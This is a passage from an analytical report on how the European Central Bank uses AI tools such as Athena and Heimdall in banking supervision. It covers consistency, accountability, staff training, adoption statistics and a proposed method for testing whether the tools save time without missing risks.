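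The paper also does not show how much European supervisors disagree. It leaves out the largest American banks, and half the banks in the 2024 sample had assets below about $184 million. The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, usually with whole teams. Repullo urged the ECB to study its own data, including whether the make-up of a Joint Supervisory Team affects the results.

### Would AI make supervisors more consistent?

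Pedro Machado, an ECB representative on the Supervisory Board, said in October 2025 that supervisors are likely to reach more consistent conclusions when they put the same question to the same data and can trace the output. He thought this would help the ECB treat banks in different countries equally.

The American results give some reason for doubt, though neither Buch nor Machado draws this conclusion from them. Even if a tool like Athena ensures that two supervisors read the same evidence about a bank's board, they can still disagree about how much a weak board should count. If disagreement in Europe also comes largely from differences in weighting, a simple comparison of each team's past weightings might help more than better summaries.

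A tool that suggests scores could have a larger effect, but it might also be riskier. Suppose ten teams assess ten similar banks and one team is too lenient. The directorate that compares their results has a good chance of noticing. But if all ten teams start from an AI assessment that underestimates the same cyber risk, their scores agree and the directorate sees no outlier. The tool has then reduced noise but made the shared error harder to see. This is also an inference, and Buch has not publicly discussed the problem in these terms.

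Supervisors should therefore sometimes assess a bank before they see the software's suggestion. If they always see the suggestion first, nobody can tell whether they agree with it or have just accepted it. Machado warned of a related problem, "deskilling", in which people routinely accept AI output and eventually lose the ability to challenge it.

### Who checks the output, and who is responsible?

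Buch's colleagues have been just as firm that people should stay in charge. In February 2024, McCaul wrote that the tools were not meant to replace supervisors and that human judgement would always be key to a reliable outcome. That September, she said generative AI would make suggestions and help with drafting and analysis, but would not take the final decisions.

Machado called confident but wrong answers from a language model "outright dangerous" in supervision and said the source evidence should always be one click away. He also said human judgement had to be central to any important output that affects a bank, which is a higher standard than having a person somewhere in the process. In his view, supervision has no single well-defined target that a machine could optimise.

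Machado described another problem that a simple human check might not catch. Banks increasingly use AI to draft the documents they send to supervisors, who increasingly use AI to review them. A well-written document might then pass through both systems without anyone noticing the underlying risk. He advised sampling the raw data, comparing the bank's account with independent indicators and questioning anything that looks too neat.

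None of these statements sets out a rule on who must check an AI answer, how thorough the check must be or who is responsible if a mistake gets through. Machado promised "clear accountability" but didn't say who would be accountable. The internal risk assessment that prototypes must pass applies to every AI use, but approving a tool is different from checking a particular answer. Machado also said that the ECB was aligning its practices with the EU's AI Act and that most of its uses fall outside the law's highest risk categories. McCaul said in February 2024 that the ECB was working on clear guidelines for using AI, so it may have more detailed internal rules.

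The gap would matter if, for example, an inspector asked Athena to summarise 300 documents and the summary left out a paragraph about a failed backup system. The inspector's report would omit it too, the Joint Supervisory Team would rely on the report, and the Governing Council would adopt a decision that didn't deal with the problem. The Governing Council would be formally responsible for the decision but would have had no practical way to find the missing paragraph. The inspector could have found it, so a rule on how many of the original documents an inspector has to read would be useful.

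### Training people to use the tools and to doubt them

Most public information about technical training comes from McCaul. In September 2024 she described the ECB's "suptech champions", supervisors who train as experts in the tools and then help colleagues in their own authority or department. By then, 45 champions in 17 national authorities had reached more than 1,000 supervisors through workshops, advice and other means. The champions also collect feedback for the developers.

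The ECB had trained almost 3,000 staff in innovation and digital transformation by then. Academic institutions taught supervisors subjects such as machine learning, programming and writing prompts for AI models. The ECB also used courses from Coursera and the business school INSEAD.

Some national experts spend six to twelve months on secondment to the teams that build the tools. These secondments involve fewer people but probably teach them more. An expert who has helped build a search tool will have seen it fail many times and can warn colleagues at home about its weak points.

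McCaul's figures measure how many people the training reached, but not whether they became better at spotting errors. The champions' main job is to encourage and support the use of the tools. A supervisor could leave a workshop able to use Athena quickly without knowing when to distrust it. Machado said the ECB was countering deskilling with targeted training, safe environments for experiments and a culture in which colleagues challenge each other, but he gave no figures for this work.

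The ECB and the Florence School of Banking and Finance also have a much larger general programme, which aims to train 6,000 supervisors over at least four years, according to The Paypers' *ECB, European University Institute to train banking supervisors*. It focuses on emerging risks, so AI is not its main subject.

Buch talks more about judgement than about technical skills. In September 2025 she said the SREP reform came with a strategy to change supervisory culture and train supervisors to use judgement, including on new risks. In December she listed a "supervisory culture initiative" as one of four parts of the wider reforms. The initiative is meant to make the reforms part of everyday decisions at the ECB and the national authorities.

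Buch's initiative is broader than the ECB's technology programmes, but the two are easy to confuse because a May 2025 ECB newsletter article on digital transformation also called for an "innovative supervisory culture". Under the reformed SREP, teams have more freedom to decide which risks to examine closely, and they need the confidence to leave some things out. With more freedom, they may also disagree more, so the training will have to cover consistency as well as confidence. In December, Buch asked researchers how the ECB could assess whether its culture had changed, which suggests that it did not yet have a good measure.

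Buch said in September 2025 that the ECB's banking supervision arm would host six doctoral candidates for 12 months through an EU-funded network on digital finance. They would work with the suptech team on research topics in that field. Buch presented this as a way to bring supervisors and academics together. The programme adds research expertise to the suptech team more than it trains existing supervisors.

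## Use and results by late 2026

In early 2024, the ECB counted more than 3,500 users of its 14 suptech applications, and its staff had proposed over 40 uses for generative AI. The user figure doesn't distinguish people who tried an application once from those who use one daily. It also predates most of the language model functions, so it can't show whether supervisors wanted them.

Only two AI assistants were available by March 2026, although the one for document reviews could cover many of the 40 proposals.

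The technology chapter of the ECB's annual report for 2025 gives no updated counts of users or applications. Its only attendance or usage figure is for the ECB's Supervision Innovators Conference, which around 1,200 people from banks, supervisors and technology firms attended. A new count of applications would be hard to interpret, because merging three tools into one would lower the count even if more people used them.

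### Faster decisions, higher costs

Buch wrote in her foreword to the annual report that that edition and later ones would include updates on the reforms and their impact. The clearest result so far is that the ECB finished the 2025 SREP cycle in October and adopted its decisions six weeks earlier than in previous years.

The ECB credits this to the SREP reform as a whole. Better IT is one of the reform's six goals, but other changes could easily account for most of the six weeks. Supervisory teams can now spread their assessments over several years, as they did for 75% of the SREP's elements in 2025. The decisions concentrate on the most severe problems, and teams deal with other findings during the year. These changes save time with or without AI because teams assess fewer things at once and write less about them.

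SREP decisions were only 4.0% of the ECB's supervisory decisions in 2025. Fit and proper decisions were far more common, so comparing the average time per candidate before and after Heimdall would better show whether that tool helps.

As it invests in digital technology, the ECB is still aiming to cut processing times for the simplest capital decisions to two weeks.

The ECB spent €689.8 million on supervision in 2025, 1.3% more than in 2024. It attributes the increase to the EU-wide stress test, new duties under an EU law on IT risks in finance, and continued investment in supervisory technology (suptech). Spending would have risen by about 3.6% if the accounting charge for two older IT systems had not dropped by €15.2 million. The 2026 budget ceiling of €706.7 million again includes money for suptech.

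Buch wants supervisors to use the hours they save for other work, so higher spending doesn't contradict her argument. Lower ECB fees would make little difference to banks, because the fees equal 0.16% of the administrative expenses and depreciation of the banks it supervises directly or indirectly. Banks would probably gain more from simpler procedures and fewer requests for information. The ECB cut the data points in one regular data collection by 18.5% for 2026, but it did so by reviewing its templates, which doesn't require AI.

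### Has the freed time gone where Buch wanted it?

The ECB launched 77 investigations of banks' internal models in 2025. It initiated only around 5% of them itself, about four, and the share was similar in 2024. Buch and Donnery had complained that banks' requests left almost no time for anything else. The figures predate the new approach to model approvals, so they are a baseline. If the reform works as Buch hopes, the share initiated by the ECB should rise.

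Two other figures in the annual report are of little use for judging the effect of the software. The number of new measures that supervisors imposed on banks fell in 2025. Banks may have had fewer problems, or supervisors may have concentrated on the serious ones, as they are meant to under the reform, or they may have missed more. The average SREP score improved from 2.6 to 2.5 (lower is better), but the ECB attributes banks' resilience partly to government support and monetary policy during recent crises.

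The ECB plans to publish indicators for the SREP reform in future annual reports. It expects them to cover the length and relevance of decisions, the timeliness of the cycle and the use of digital tools to follow up on findings. The last of these would give outsiders regular data on use, which they now lack, but would not show whether supervisors who use the tools do better work than those who don't.

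The ECB wrote in the technology chapter that the new tools give faster access to information, make supervisory analysis more consistent and let supervisors focus on decisions that need judgement. The chapter includes no measurements of these effects.

### Buch's statements in 2026

Buch's foreword is more cautious about results than the technology chapter is. She wrote that the reforms "are freeing up supervisory capacity", but described the main benefit as still to come, writing that supervisors "will" be able to spot weaknesses earlier. She mentioned AI only as something banks need to govern properly. She presented the report to the European Parliament's economic committee in March, according to LexisNexis' *EU financial services* (2026).

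On 22 September, Buch gave a speech in Amsterdam about digital innovation and banks' business models. She said that more than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI. The same figures appeared in a paper for her meeting on 9 November with the Eurogroup, the finance ministers of the euro area.

The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), the Eurogroup paper, also contains Buch's most recent position on the supervisors' own tools. It describes digital tools as "an important lever we are using" to make supervision more efficient, effective and risk-based. In May 2024 Buch had said only that the ECB would explore generative AI for routine tasks. The newer wording refers to tools already in use, but "digital tools" includes plenty of software without AI, and the sentence doesn't include an estimate of the time saved.

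Most of the paper's discussion of AI is about banks. Advanced models make it quicker and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in IT systems. After a letter from the ECB in July, all supervised banks had to submit action plans on this risk by the end of October, and supervisors were assessing the plans in November. With more than a hundred banks responding, supervisors had a lot to read, and comparing documents like these is the kind of work the ECB built Athena to do.

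### Are supervisors behind the banks?

Supervisors look furthest behind in the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions published in December 2025. Only 2% of the supervisors surveyed had generative AI in sustained use, according to an S&P Global article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues. Guest authors from Digital Transformation Solutions helped write the article, so it isn't an independent reading of the survey.

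Set beside Buch's 85% for banks, 2% looks alarming. But other surveys of supervisors produce very different numbers, mainly because they count different things.

| Who | Date | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks under ECB supervision | Figure given in September 2026 | Any use of generative AI | 85% |
| 148 supervisors worldwide | Published December 2025 | Sustained use of generative AI | 2% |
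| The same 148 supervisors | Published December 2025 | Sustained use, limited use or pilots | 34% |
| 130 central banks and regulators worldwide | October 2025 to January 2026 | "Advanced" adoption of any AI | 20% |
| 35 supervisory authorities | 2026 | Any use of AI in supervision | 74% |

The 2% covers only authorities that had put generative AI into sustained use and kept improving it. Another 16% had deployed it on a limited scale, and 16% were running pilots. A bank probably has to do much less to count among Buch's 85%, since one team using a chatbot to summarise documents might be enough.

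The S&P article allows a fairer comparison. Fernández and colleagues report that 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed generative AI and another 43% were using it in specific teams or workflows. The combined 73% is still far higher than the 18% of supervisors with limited or sustained deployment.

The samples differ too. Buch's figures describe the largest banks in the euro area, which can afford big technology budgets, while the Cambridge survey includes authorities in poor countries with very few IT specialists. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* reports that 85% of financial authorities in advanced economies use suptech of any kind, compared with a much smaller share elsewhere. A world average is therefore a poor guide to the ECB, which had language models in Athena by 2025.

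Among the 35 authorities in Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), 74.3% were using AI, up from 24.2% in the previous year's survey. A few different respondents could shift the result by several percentage points in a sample this small, but could hardly explain a tripling. The most common uses were summarising and preparing documents, and 45.7% used AI for data analysis, according to Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026).

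The 20% in the table comes from CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, asked financial firms a similar question and found advanced adoption at 40% of them. Among the regulators, 48% were still exploring AI or not engaged with it. Respondents rated their own progress, and participation was voluntary, so organisations with an interest in AI may be overrepresented.

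Wellington and Resch (2025), in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, report that 197 authorities had at least one suptech tool, up from 54 in 2022. This widely quoted figure is a poor measure of AI use because an ordinary dashboard can count as suptech. Some of the increase may also come from more authorities reporting.

Whether the gap matters depends on what supervisors need AI for. Fernández and colleagues argue that slow adoption could leave supervisors less able to assess banks' AI models and follow fast-moving risks. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of supervisors said they lacked the capability to assess AI-based tools. But supervisors don't need AI for everything banks do with it, such as serving customers and detecting payment fraud, because those tasks aren't part of bank supervision. A supervisor can also demand test results for a bank's credit model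 without running a similar model. Hands-on experience would mostly help supervisors know which failures to ask about.

### Time savings at other authorities

A few authorities have reported how much time AI saves on particular tasks. In Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the University of Trento built a tool that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. It cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes, according to Fernández and colleagues. They also interviewed an unnamed central bank where an AI agent cut risk reviews of supervised firms from a week to less than a day and raised issues that staff might have missed.

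These large savings make Buch's hopes for routine work more believable, but neither example includes an error rate. A CONSOB analyst who needed another hour to check the tool's findings would still save almost three hours per case. If nobody checked them, mistakes made in those ten minutes could take far longer to deal with later.

Like many other regulators, the ECB has shown little evidence of AI's value. CCAF found that 63% of regulators and 55% of financial firms had difficulty measuring AI's value to them.

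### How to test the tools properly

The banks' action plans on AI and cyber risk would suit a test of an AI assistant, because each bank answered the same request. The ECB could pick half of the plans at random for supervisors to review with the assistant, while colleagues review the rest without it.

The first thing to record would be the hours spent on each plan, including time spent opening sources and correcting the assistant. If a review takes four hours by hand, or one hour with the assistant plus an hour and a half of checking, the assistant saves an hour and a half.

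The ECB would also need to know what each group missed, because faster reviews are of little use if supervisors overlook more. Both groups could review the same 20 plans, while a few experienced supervisors read those plans in full, without AI, and list every serious weakness. If they found 50, and reviewers without the assistant caught 44 but reviewers with it caught only 40, the faster reviews would have missed four more weaknesses. The ECB should also count false alarms, because a tool could avoid missing weaknesses by flagging everything.

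To measure consistency, two teams could review the same plan separately and compare their conclusions. A shared tool can lead teams to make the same errors, so more agreement among teams using the assistant would be an improvement only if they missed no more problems than teams working without it.

Buch cares most about finding problems earlier, which would take years to measure. Supervisors could record when they first identified a weakness and when it caused a loss, an outage or a breach of the rules. Bank failures are too rare to use for this. The ECB could give a new tool to some teams a year before others and see whether the gap between the two dates grew for the early users.

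In 2025 the ECB developed a framework for evaluating its own supervision. The ECB warns that results may not appear in financial data, may come late and may depend on outside events, so it expects Joint Supervisory Teams to set objectives and choose indicators while planning an activity. The same rule would make sense for software. Heimdall has been in use since 2022, so a clean before-and-after comparison is no longer possible unless someone had already recorded how long assessments took and what they missed. The ECB can still collect those figures before supervisors start using the assistants that are in development.
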